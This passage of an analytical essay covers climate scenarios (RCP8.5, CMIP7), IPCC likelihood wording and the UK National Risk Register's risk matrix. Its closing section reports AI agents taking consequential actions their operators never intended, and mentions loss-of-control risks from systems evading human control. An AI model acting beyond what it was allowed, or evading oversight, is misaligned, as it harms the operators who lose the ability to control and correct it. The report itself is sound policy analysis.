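Many users nevertheless came to treat RCP8.5 as the expected result of doing nothing. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. The division of labour in 2007 probably contributed, since climate modellers could run the pathway without looking at its assumptions about coal. *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) reported that a sizeable share of recent studies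 of climate impacts used the pathway and that people frequently called it "business as usual".

Much of the problem came from calling RCP8.5 "business as usual". In the futures cone, that phrase describes the projected future, at the centre. RCP8.5 was near the outer edge of the no-policy scenarios, so the label presented a severe case as the most expected one without anybody estimating its probability.

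### The critique of 2020 and the replies

Criticism had started by 2017, when Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi asked whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5 to happen. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters brought the argument to a wider audience in January 2020 with a comment in *Nature*, *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*. They asked scientists to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They thought RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible each year because clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had levelled off.

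Some replies were about how people would use the argument. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, noted that a newspaper opinion piece had already used an earlier version of it, by Hausfather, to play down the need for rapid emissions cuts. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was content to drop the phrase "business as usual", as the IPCC had already suggested, but didn't think this would change much of substance.

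Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) offered a more technical defence in August, in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that RCP8.5's cumulative emissions so far were within 1% of the historical total, and that it was the closest of the four pathways to the emissions expected up to mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters answered that two mid-range scenarios from a newer set fitted near-term emissions much better than RCP8.5's successor did. Schwalm and colleagues replied that RCP8.5 was "neither problematic nor misleading", and that the critics had concentrated on fossil fuel emissions instead of total emissions.

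The 1% match is weak evidence for the later decades of the scenario. Emissions pathways start from the same place and take decades to separate, so several can fit the early years. A good match up to 2020, or even 2050, is relevant to a study of flooding in 2045, but it provides little support for the very large growth in coal use later in the century.

A reply in *Climate Scenarios and Reality*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, makes the fair point that RCP8.5 could also be useful without being likely. Climate modellers may want to simulate a strong forcing so that the response stands out clearly from natural variation. The problem arises when a study presents the results as a forecast.

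The label was also hard to remove. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian research centre, found it widespread in scientific and popular writing. The same year, Chris Field and Marcia McNutt, two prominent American scientists, wrote that describing RCP8.5 as business as usual "remains 100% accurate". Pielke (2026) quotes them at the start of *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, his account of the scenario's retirement.

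### The scenarios of 2026

That retirement came in April 2026, with the design for a new round of climate modelling. Every several years, modelling groups around the world run a shared set of scenarios to compare results. The current round, CMIP7, is the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project and will inform the next IPCC assessment. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe the seven CMIP7 scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They say that emissions as high as those of SSP5-8.5, which had replaced RCP8.5 in the previous round, "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions.

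The final emissions data followed on 1 September. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran them through a simple climate model 841 times, using different settings each time, all consistent with the evidence on how the climate responds.

| Scenario | What happens to emissions | Warming in 2100, median (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
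| High-to-low | High until mid-century, then net zero CO2 by 2100 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-low | Medium until 2040, then a decline to net zero CO2 by 2100 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Cuts aimed at staying below 2°C | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-negative | Late cuts, then large-scale removal of CO2 | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very low | The fastest plausible cuts | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

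The highest scenarios in the three previous generations all gave between 4.6 and 4.9°C in the same climate model. The percentages in the last column describe how much the climate might warm if emissions follow a given scenario, but not how likely that scenario is.

Van Vuuren and colleagues still decline to give scenario probabilities. Several teams have now produced probabilistic projections of emissions, but Van Vuuren and colleagues say the necessary judgements are "not widely shared across the community", which is close to what IPCC authors said in 2001. They require every scenario to be plausible, which they define as having a non-negligible likelihood, but they set no numerical threshold. They consider a scenario implausible if its likelihood is too low to matter for the purposes of the exercise, and they suggest that a plausible one should have a causal path that fits current science.

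This definition mixes a test of knowledge (the causal path) with a test of probability ("non-negligible"), as users of the futures cone often do. The relevance test adds a third consideration, severity, because the worse an outcome would be, the smaller the probability that is worth studying. For example, a study might leave out a 1% chance of a cooler summer but include a 1% chance of losing a major ice sheet.

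The designers do expect the top and bottom scenarios, which must be "as high as plausible" and "as low as plausible", to be less likely than those in between. They say that High is not business as usual, and that even Medium, which freezes policy at its 2025 level, should not be read as the most likely future. They leave the question of likelihoods for later research.

High's plausibility also depends on the unrealistic assumption that more than 3°C of warming does the economy no harm. The modellers left out the effects of climate change on farming, energy use and economic growth because other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate those effects and would otherwise count them twice. The designers acknowledge that this omission matters most for the high scenarios. Severe damage might lower emissions by slowing growth, or raise them by breaking down international cooperation.

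### Never likely, or no longer likely?

The new design caused a political row. On 16 May 2026, President Trump posted that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that RCP8.5 was wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, point out that the IPCC does not develop, control or own the scenarios and had published no such admission. A White House order of May 2025 had already listed RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science. RealClimate called the uproar bad faith, since scientists have written new scenarios for every round and had planned this update for years.

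Pielke, a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, welcomed the change but went further than its designers, who had called the old high-end scenarios implausible. He wrote that they "describe impossible futures". But no physical law prevented the world from building more coal plants. The scenario's critics mostly argued that people wouldn't want to build them, or that the world might run short of coal that was economical to mine. Pielke also denies that cheaper renewables and climate policy are the reasons for the change.

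He has a point about the reasons, because RCP8.5 was improbable from the start. Hausfather and colleagues tried to separate what had changed in the world from what people had misread. Medium is about 1.7°C cooler in 2100 than RCP8.5, but they compare it with the average no-policy scenario, which gave around 3.5°C. On that comparison, progress in policy and technology has lowered expected warming by about 0.7°C. The remaining 1°C or so is the gap between RCP8.5 and the no-policy average, not a fall in expected warming. They admit that nobody can know what would have happened without the progress, so the 0.7°C estimate is quite uncertain.

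Even announcements that RCP8.5 was being retired repeated the old error. The Week's *The worst-case climate scenario just got better* introduced it as a scenario "deemed to be the 'business-as-usual' model", then described it as the worst that climate change could get.

Lower emissions at the top of the range do not rule out severe warming. The World Climate Research Programme, which runs the modelling project, notes in its *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 because the climate may respond more strongly than expected. The new round should show this uncertainty better than the last, because many models will now calculate from emissions how much carbon dioxide stays in the air. Earlier rounds supplied every model with the same concentrations. Warming also continues after 2100, and in Hausfather's results the Medium scenario has a one-in-four chance of passing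 4°C by 2150.

### What happens when users supply the probabilities

The seven new scenarios illustrate Schneider's concern. If a bank treats them as equally likely, it will calculate average warming of 2.3°C for 2100, well below Hausfather's estimate of 2.9°C under current policies. It will also calculate a 43% chance of staying below 2°C, because three of the seven medians are below that level. But the designers wrote three low scenarios because researchers had several questions about the Paris Agreement's temperature goals. If they had written only one, the bank would have calculated a 20% chance.

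The effect on the tail is larger. Reading between Hausfather's percentiles, the chance of more than 4°C in 2100 is roughly 4% under Medium and 78% under the old SSP5-8.5. Suppose an analyst gives Medium a probability of 90% and a return to SSP5-8.5 emissions a probability of 5%:

- Medium contributes 0.90 × 4% = 3.6 percentage points to the chance of exceeding 4°C.
- SSP5-8.5 contributes 0.05 × 78% = 3.9 percentage points.

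The improbable scenario contributes more to the tail than the probable one. If its probability is only 0.5%, its contribution falls to 0.4 points and leaving it out makes little difference. The designers of the new scenarios may well have meant a probability that low, but "implausible" could also describe the higher one.

Experts can supply probabilities when asked. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, asked experts to compare ranges of emissions in 2100 two at a time and say which was more likely. The researchers used these comparisons to work out each expert's probability distribution, once assuming business as usual and once assuming climate policy. The experts differed widely, but they clearly did not consider all emission levels equally likely. Their distributions also differed from those that models produced. The researchers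 thought the experts might be taking account of things the models omit, but groupthink and a poor feel for slow processes could also explain the difference.

Detlef van Vuuren took part in that study and later led the design of the CMIP7 scenarios, so the refusal to publish probabilities was an informed choice. Ho's experts disagreed widely, which supports the view that no single set of probabilities should be made official. But their disagreement doesn't support weighting the scenarios equally, since none of their judgements resembled equal weights. Publishing the range of their estimates would give the Rotterdam engineer more information than publishing no probabilities at all.

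### The likelihood words and the confidence scale

The IPCC is much more willing to give probabilities for the physical climate. It uses a fixed vocabulary in which each term stands for a range of probabilities.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | more than 50% |
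| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Most of the ranges are nested, so an event with a 97% chance counts as likely, very likely and extremely likely. Authors normally use the narrowest term that the evidence supports.

The bottom of the scale is as coarse as the futures cone, since "exceptionally unlikely" covers both one chance in a hundred and one in a billion. The vocabulary suits statements such as estimates of how much the world will warm under a given scenario, but it was not made for ranking disasters.

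A second scale describes how far the authors trust a finding. They judge the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how far experts agree, then assign one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence is different from probability. For example, one can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Scientists may have low confidence in an estimate of ice-sheet collapse because the processes are poorly understood, but low confidence does not imply that the collapse is likely or unlikely.

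"Low confidence" beside a frightening estimate means that experts can't say much about its probability, but a planner can easily take it to mean that the outcome is unlikely. Low confidence is often a reason to worry more, because a poorly understood risk can turn out larger than the estimate as well as smaller.

### How readers understood the words

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether the likelihood words convey what the IPCC intends. In an early US experiment, published in 2009, they asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities its authors had in mind. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues extended the test to 25 samples from 24 countries, with more than 10,000 participants reading in 17 languages.

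Participants read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 assessment that each contained the term "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the intended probability and the lowest and highest values the term could mean. The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups. One group saw the terms alone and could consult the IPCC's table of definitions. The other saw a numerical range beside the term in each sentence, so "very likely" came with a note that it meant more than 90%.

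When people saw only the words, their estimates were too close to 50%. They read "very likely" as less likely than the IPCC meant and "very unlikely" as more likely, even though they had access to the definitions. Adding the numerical range to the sentence brought estimates closer to the official meaning and helped people tell the terms apart. The pattern was similar across all the samples, so translation was not the main problem.

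Adding numbers beside the words is easy, and the samples were large and varied enough to make the result hard to dismiss. But the participants were volunteers reading isolated sentences, and officials who work with the reports every week may interpret the words more accurately. Even with the numbers, some participants' interpretations fell outside the official range.

A reader who takes a 5% chance of a severe outcome to be 25% will overstate the expected loss by a factor of five. This error is a poor correction for people's habit of ignoring unlikely disasters, because the same reader will also underestimate a 90% chance of serious damage.

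### Low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes

An assessment that reports only likely ranges can leave out most of the risk. By definition, up to a third of the probability may lie outside a likely range, and the worst outcomes lie above it. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report addressed this in 2021 by featuring "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes" prominently. Their probability is low or not well known, but their effects on society and ecosystems could be very large. According to the report, risk assessment should include them even though scientists do not expect them. Examples include ice sheet collapse, abrupt changes in ocean circulation and warming well above the assessed very likely range.

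This category resembles a list of wild cards, with two useful differences. Scientists must have a physical mechanism before including an outcome, and they can include it without knowing its probability. An outcome can qualify because of its severity, so nobody has to argue first about whether it belongs among the probable futures.

The label "low-likelihood" is unfortunate because the category covers outcomes whose probability is "low or not well known", and the label describes only the first kind. A minister will therefore see "low-likelihood" even on an outcome that experts know too little about to give any probability.

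Sea level shows how the category works. Under SSP5-8.5, the report gave a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, relative to the 1995–2014 average. That range leaves out some processes that could make ice sheets lose ice much faster. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock below sea level, and in places the rock slopes downward inland. As the ice retreats down such a slope, its edge stands in deeper water and gets thicker, so more ice flows out. Tall ice cliffs at the edge might also collapse under their own weight. With such processes included, the report could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150, though it attached low confidence to both figures.

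An engineer can use the 2-metre figure to check whether a barrier could be raised later, without building for 2 metres now. But the figure assumes emissions that the designers of the CMIP7 scenarios now call implausible. Some evidence on the ice is also reassuring. Morlighem and colleagues (2024) modelled Thwaites Glacier, one of the largest in West Antarctica, and did not find that runaway cliff collapse was likely this century, though the glacier still retreated by other means. The 2-metre figure may not apply to the new High scenario, but dropping the old scenario does not show that the danger has gone. How fast ice sheets respond at 3.3°C needs its own assessment.

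### Storylines

The Sixth Assessment Report often presents such outcomes as storylines. *Storylines* (Shepherd and colleagues, 2018) defines a storyline as a physically self-consistent unfolding of past events, or of plausible future ones. Researchers focus on what drives the events and whether those drivers are plausible, and they don't assign the storyline a probability in advance.

Researchers can build a storyline from a real storm. They keep its winds and pressure patterns as they were, then run a weather model with a warmer sea and more moisture in the air. They feed the resulting rainfall into a flood model to see which roads and hospitals would flood. They can then tell a city what the storm would do in a warmer climate, even though they have not estimated how often it will occur. The effect of warming on rainfall is often better understood than its effect on the paths that storms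 take.

Shepherd's group argues that the usual approach guards against overstating risk more than against understating it. Scientists who report only what they can state with confidence may say nothing about a region where the models disagree, and officials can take that to mean there is no risk. If the storm track might shift in either of two ways, officials could plan with two storylines, one for each shift.

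As in scenario planning, vivid detail can make a storyline too convincing. A researcher can also choose the storm that best suits an argument. A physically consistent storyline, like a plausible future in the cone, can have almost any probability. Storylines work best for finding weak points in a particular system, but a ministry comparing floods with pandemics needs at least upper and lower bounds on the probability of each.

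### Collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the far north the water cools, becomes denser, sinks and returns south at depth. Extra rain and meltwater from Greenland make the surface water less salty and lighter, so less of it sinks. The circulation then brings less salt north, which makes the surface water lighter still. Past some threshold this feedback could stop the sinking, and restarting it might take centuries. If it stopped, northern Europe would cool sharply, tropical rain belts would move and sea level would rise further along parts of the North American coast.

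In 2013 the IPCC judged a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation this century "very unlikely", which means a chance of at most 10%. In 2021 it judged the circulation very likely to weaken, but gave no probability of collapse. Instead it expressed "medium confidence" that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. The new wording reflected the IPCC's greater uncertainty, but it left planners without a probability to use in their calculations, because medium confidence can't be converted into a percentage.

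Later studies disagree about how well the timing of a collapse can be estimated. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen (2023) looked for early warnings in sea surface temperatures since 1870. A system close to a threshold recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations grow and last longer. The Ditlevsens found this pattern in part of the North Atlantic, extrapolated it, and estimated a collapse around mid-century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095. Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) showed that such extrapolations depend heavily on the assumptions and temperature data used. By varying these, they got collapse dates from 2050 to beyond the year 8000.

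Climate models give different results. Baker and colleagues (2025) subjected 34 of them to extreme increases in carbon dioxide or fresh water. The circulation weakened but did not stop completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept pulling deep water to the surface, and that water has to sink again somewhere. Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) examined model runs that continue for centuries after 2100. The deep circulation in the North Atlantic eventually shut down in all the runs with very high emissions and in some with intermediate and low emissions, leaving only a weak and shallow flow.

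These results conflict less than the headlines about them suggest. The circulation can avoid stopping completely and still carry so little heat that Europe cools. A run that ends in 2100 may also miss a shutdown that was already on its way. The extended runs with very high emissions again use SSP5-8.5, which now looks remote, so their unanimous result is less worrying than the scattered shutdowns under lower emissions. The share of models in which the circulation shuts down is not a probability, because modelling groups share methods and many models leave out meltwater from Greenland.

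On this evidence, a complete collapse before 2100 looks unlikely, though no one has a good basis for saying whether its probability is 10% or 1%. An irreversible decline that begins this century and ends in a later shutdown is much harder to call unlikely. Both go by the same name, but "low-likelihood" fits a collapse before 2100 much better than it fits the slower decline.

A government could begin with a storyline in which the circulation shuts down over several decades, then ask what happens to wheat, heating demand and ports. Some of the answers would justify measures that are cheap or useful anyway, such as better ocean monitoring and more varied crops. To decide on larger spending, the government would need at least a range of probabilities. If a shutdown would cost a country £2 trillion, a 10% chance means an expected loss of £200 billion and a 1% chance means £20 billion. A £50 billion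 programme that prevents the whole loss would be worth it at 10% but not at 1%. The damage also has no clear upper limit, which complicates the calculation. The economist Martin Weitzman addressed this problem in his theorem on catastrophic tails.

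## The UK National Risk Register before and after Covid-19

Unlike the designers of climate scenarios, who decline to publish probabilities, the British government puts a likelihood on most of the disasters it plans for. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It covers 95 risks, including heatwaves, chemical attacks and the failure of the power grid, and its readers are mainly emergency planners, companies and charities. Pandemic influenza was near the top of the register for years before Covid-19, which some futurists have called a wild card, but the country was still badly prepared.

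### How a risk gets its score

Officials start by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), this is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding "highly unlikely extremes". For river flooding, they assume a flood that lasts two weeks in a large urban area and cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. According to a methods paper lodged with the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), every risk needs such a scenario because officials might otherwise compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another.

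Analysts then estimate how likely the scenario is. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* defines likelihood as the percentage chance that the scenario happens at least once in the assessment period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. For an attack, analysts combine judgements of whether anyone intends it, whether they are capable of it, and how vulnerable the target is.

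Impact has seven dimensions, including deaths and injuries, economic cost and the loss of essential services. The impact score depends mainly on the most severe consequences. Likelihood and impact are each scored from 1 to 5, so every risk falls in one of 25 squares on a grid.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Deaths, on the 2023 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 |
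| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | above 25% | Catastrophic | more than 1,000 |

The upper limit of the moderate band still seems to be 200 deaths, the figure that Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives for the 2026 edition.

The register excludes the most extreme versions of each risk before anyone scores it. Its pandemic entry describes one severe pandemic but gives planners no figure for the chance of one ten times worse.

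The 2026 register puts the chance of a pandemic at 5–25% over five years, rates the impact as catastrophic, and assumes that up to half the population falls ill. There have been four influenza pandemics in about a century, which implies an 18% chance over five years, so the register's range is consistent with the record for pandemics of any severity. But the score is supposed to be the chance of the scenario as written, and a pandemic that makes half the country ill should be rarer than pandemics in general. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) rates health threats separately in its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026). GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* reports that the agency puts the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic above 25% over five years. The two assessments may describe pandemics of different severity,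 in which case both figures could be right.

The different periods can also put equally likely risks in different rows. An attack with a 4% chance in two years goes in the 1–5% row. If the threat stays constant, the attack has about a 10% chance in five years, but a flood with that same five-year chance goes in the row above.

### Two entries for disease in 2017

The 2017 edition, the last before Covid-19, had one entry for pandemic influenza and another for emerging infectious diseases. In the influenza entry, up to half the population would have symptoms and between 20,000 and 750,000 people would die. In the emerging diseases entry, several thousand people would have symptoms and up to 100 would die.

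Covid-19 fell under the register's entry for emerging diseases. By the end of 2023, more than 235,000 people in the UK had died with Covid-19 recorded on their death certificates, over 2,000 times the number of deaths given in that entry. The total is well within the register's range for influenza, the only disease for which the government had considered a respiratory pandemic on this scale and given it the top impact score.

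The low figure for emerging diseases looks like the reference-class error that Goodwin and Wright describe. The recent examples were SARS, which killed fewer than 800 people worldwide in 2002–03, and MERS, which had caused outbreaks mostly in hospitals. Both were coronaviruses that spread poorly from people without symptoms, so health workers could stop them by isolating patients. But the next coronavirus could behave differently. Officials needed to ask how bad a new respiratory virus of any family could be if it spread as easily as influenza and killed more of the people it infected.

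The split between the two entries mattered, even though a plan for 750,000 deaths might seem adequate for 235,000. The influenza plan assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading, so it aimed to treat the sick, manage the dead and keep services running until a vaccine arrived. The country had a stockpile of antiviral drugs that worked against influenza but not against a coronavirus, and it had no system for testing and tracing contacts on a national scale.

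### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. It concluded that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic and that the state's emergency planning had failed its citizens. The only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and ministers virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. The Inquiry called the system labyrinthine because responsibility was spread over so many committees and agencies.

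Several of the faults lay in the risk assessment. Officials had relied too heavily on a single scenario, influenza, and had planned mostly for coping with the disease and too little for preventing its spread. They had not properly considered how one emergency could lead to others, or how a long one would affect people who were already poor or in bad health. The assessment also had little connection to the country's capacity, so a high score for a pandemic did not ensure that anyone built a testing system. Ministers received too narrow a range of scientific advice and did too little to challenge it.

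The report made ten recommendations. One was that the government should stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range for each risk, including how the emergency could be prevented and how it would affect vulnerable people. Others included a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, outside "red teams" to challenge the government's plans, and an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness.

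The government replied in January 2025. Its later implementation update lists measures including new crisis-management guidance called the Amber Book, a UK Resilience Academy to train planners, an updated risk register and a Resilience Action Plan. In autumn 2025 the government ran Exercise Pegasus, a large national rehearsal for a pandemic. Since the 2025 edition, according to BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025), officials have updated the assessment whenever the evidence changes. Before that, they revised the whole register every couple of years.

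The pandemic entry has improved since 2017. It now covers "disease X", an unknown pathogen, so planners no longer have to guess the right virus. According to the guide, more or fewer than half the population could fall ill, depending on the pathogen. But officials still score one reasonable worst case for each risk, a practice the Inquiry asked them to move away from. A government could keep that scenario for planning hospital beds and add two others, a mild disease that spreads fast and a deadly one that spreads slowly. These would need different responses even if they killed the same number of people.

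### Cox's results on risk matrices

The matrix itself has problems that more scenarios would not solve. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox defined the true size of a risk as its expected loss and examined mathematically how often a matrix would rank two risks correctly.

Cox found that a typical risk matrix could correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Many of the other pairs get the same rating even if one risk is far larger, which Cox called range compression. In the 2026 register, for example, a pandemic shares a square with the loss of drinking water. A matrix can also rate the smaller of two risks higher. Its ratings can't guide spending, because they don't include what a countermeasure costs or how much of the risk it removes.

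His most striking result concerns cases where rare risks are the severe ones. Take a matrix with only four squares, in which probability and severity each run from 0 to 1 and the boundary on each scale is 0.5. A hazard that is low on both scales gets the rating "low", and one that is high on a single scale gets "medium". Now suppose severity falls as probability rises, so that the two always add up to 0.75:

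- A common, mild hazard has a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10. Its expected loss is 0.065, and its rating is medium.
- A rare, severe hazard has a probability of 0.10 and a severity of 0.65. Its expected loss is also 0.065, and its rating is medium.
- A hazard in between has 0.375 on both scales. Its expected loss is 0.141, and its rating is low.

Every hazard on the line that the matrix rates low has a larger expected loss than every hazard on it that the matrix rates medium. Cox called such a matrix "worse than useless" because a manager who uses it to choose between a low-rated and a medium-rated hazard will always choose the wrong one, while a coin toss would be wrong only half the time.

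Real risks often follow this pattern. For example, small floods are common and enormous ones are rare. But the British grid is much finer than the four-square one, so it is worth checking how far the result applies to it.

On the UK scales, unlike in Cox's example, each boundary is five times the one before, for both likelihood and deaths. Moving up one row and left one column therefore leaves the expected number of deaths roughly unchanged. If the two scores are added together, a risk whose total is at least two points higher than another's always has more expected deaths, provided both risks score between 2 and 4 on both scales. If the totals differ by one point, the risk with the higher total can have fewer expected deaths, by up to a factor of five, which is a tolerable error for a planning tool.

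The guarantee does not hold at the edges of the grid, where some bands have no limit on one side and where the catastrophic risks are. Suppose a matrix rates risks from green (lowest) to red (highest), and every red risk must be larger than every green one. Cox proved that if the square for the least likely and least severe risks is green, no square in the bottom row can be red.

The bottom row contains probabilities down to zero. An event with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a million people has an expected loss of 0.001 deaths, while an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing five people has an expected loss of 0.005. The second event belongs in the green square, so rating the first event's square red would break the rule. But that square also contains an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people, which has an expected loss of 1,000 deaths, so no single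 rating suits everything in the square.

### A thousandfold difference in one band

The right-hand column has a similar problem because the top impact band has no upper limit. Two imaginary risks over the next five years show this. Risk C, the collapse of a large dam, has a 10% chance of happening and would kill 2,000 people. Risk D, an engineered pandemic, has a 0.5% chance and would kill 2 million people in the UK. Both count as catastrophic on the 2023 scale, although D would kill a thousand times as many people.

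- C: 0.10 × 2,000 = 200 expected deaths
- D: 0.005 × 2,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths

C has a likelihood score of 4 and D has a score of 2, so C sits two rows above D in the same column and looks like the more serious risk, even though D's expected loss is 50 times larger. Their expected losses would be equal only if D's probability were 1 in 10,000, and a planner couldn't see that point on the matrix either, because it lies inside the bottom row.

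Adding more bands would help. If each new band again started at five times the deaths of the one before, the sixth would start at 5,000 deaths and D would belong in the ninth. The matrix would then be wide and mostly empty, which may be one reason nobody draws it that way. Officials could instead keep the existing grid and print the estimated deaths and a probability range beside each catastrophic risk. Some of these estimates would be unreliable, but readers could at least see which risks differ a thousandfold.

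### A tool for building capabilities

Defenders of the register reply that it was never meant to rank risks by expected loss. In the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office explained that the scenarios help the country prepare for a broad range of emergencies and are not predictions. The same argument appears in the 2026 guide. Many disasters have the same consequences, such as power cuts, crowded hospitals and people who need somewhere to sleep, so the government keeps stockpiles and response teams that it can use whatever the cause.

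This is a good defence against much of Cox's critique. A fire service doesn't need to know whether a flood or a terrorist attack has the larger expected loss before it buys boats and radios. The approach also gives some protection against events that nobody has listed, for the same reason that Goodwin and Wright recommend spare capacity.

The case for planning around common consequences is less convincing for the worst risks. How much of a shared capability the country needs depends on how bad the largest emergency could be and how likely that is. A stockpile for 2,000 casualties is little use if there are 2 million. Some capabilities are also needed for only one kind of disaster. Hardly any emergency other than a pandemic requires a country to test hundreds of thousands of people a day and trace their contacts, so a planner who looked for consequences common to floods, fires and power cuts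 would never have identified that need.

People also use the matrix to rank risks, whatever its purpose. The UK Government guide lists the "most significant risks" and says that likelihood and impact determine which risks are included. A council with money for two projects could reasonably start with that list.

### Proposals for reform

Two reviews had raised several of these problems before the Inquiry reported. A House of Lords committee chaired by James Arbuthnot, a former defence minister, published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021. The committee objected to the secrecy of the assessment and to its time horizon, which had shrunk to two years, and it wanted more attention to how one failure leads to another. It proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer, who could press departments to act.

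The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the assessment method for the government in 2021 and published its lessons in *Building resilience* in 2023. It recommended using several scenarios for each risk and bringing in more outside experts. It also thought planners should give more weight to impact and to the country's preparedness, and less to likelihood, when they decide what to work on. That would suit rare catastrophes, because their likelihood is usually the least reliable figure.

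| Proposal | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Publish more of the classified assessment | The 2023 register drew directly on it for the first time |
| Look further ahead than two years | Five years for accidents and natural hazards, still two for attacks |
| Use more outside experts | Panels from industry, charities and universities now review the risks |
| Study linked risks | Officials look for linked and compound risks at each update |
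| Use several scenarios for each risk | Entries can describe variations, but the score is for one worst case |
| Give preparedness more weight | The matrix still shows only likelihood and impact |
| Create an independent office with a chief risk officer | A head of resilience inside the Cabinet Office instead |

The government has mostly adopted the proposals that improve the information going into the assessment. It has been slower to change the matrix or to give anyone outside the Cabinet Office authority over it. The Cabinet Office's Resilience Action Plan (2025) does include work on a comprehensive assessment of the UK's resilience, which could eventually provide the missing measure of preparedness. Even a simple measure would help planners choose between catastrophic risks with similar scores, because they should usually work on the one the country isn't ready for.

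### Where AI goes

AI first appeared in the register in 2023. Tech Monitor reported that the entry described AI's risks as both chronic and acute. The government defines an acute risk as a discrete event that needs an emergency response, such as a fire or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk is a continuous challenge that erodes security, the economy or people's way of life over many years. The government now classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, so it has no likelihood score and no square on the matrix.

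The UK Government covers chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. Officials thought probabilities were less effective for long-lasting problems that affect whole systems, so they used foresight methods such as workshops and scenarios to describe 26 risks. Their entry on AI covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, lost jobs, cyber attacks and an arms race between countries. They warn that progress could outpace safety measures and link AI to the design of biological weapons. The entry does not mention loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

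The analysis also advises organisations that want to run their own workshops not to dwell on "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives", because the future will most likely be a mixture of good and bad. This is sensible advice for a company planning its training budget, but poor advice for finding catastrophic risks, because the most likely future is not the one that causes most of the expected loss.

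In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for the Cabinet Office that the existing register already treated AI as a chronic risk. He said that a separate AI risk register, kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, did include loss-of-control scenarios, but he gave no likelihood or impact for them. The 2026 edition came out in July with new entries on cyber attacks against data centres, water and police systems, and on the failure of digital services. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* does not list loss of control among the additions, and the guide does not list it among the significant risks. It does not appear to have its own entry in the public register.

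The government has nevertheless taken the subject seriously elsewhere. The House of Lords Library notes that the head of MI5 spoke in October 2025 of possible future risks from autonomous systems that evade human control, and that the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has teams working on the problem. In September 2026, the minister for AI told Parliament about a series of incidents that summer (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had worked for hours or days with little supervision and taken consequential actions that their operators never intended. The AI Security Institute itself ran some of these agents.

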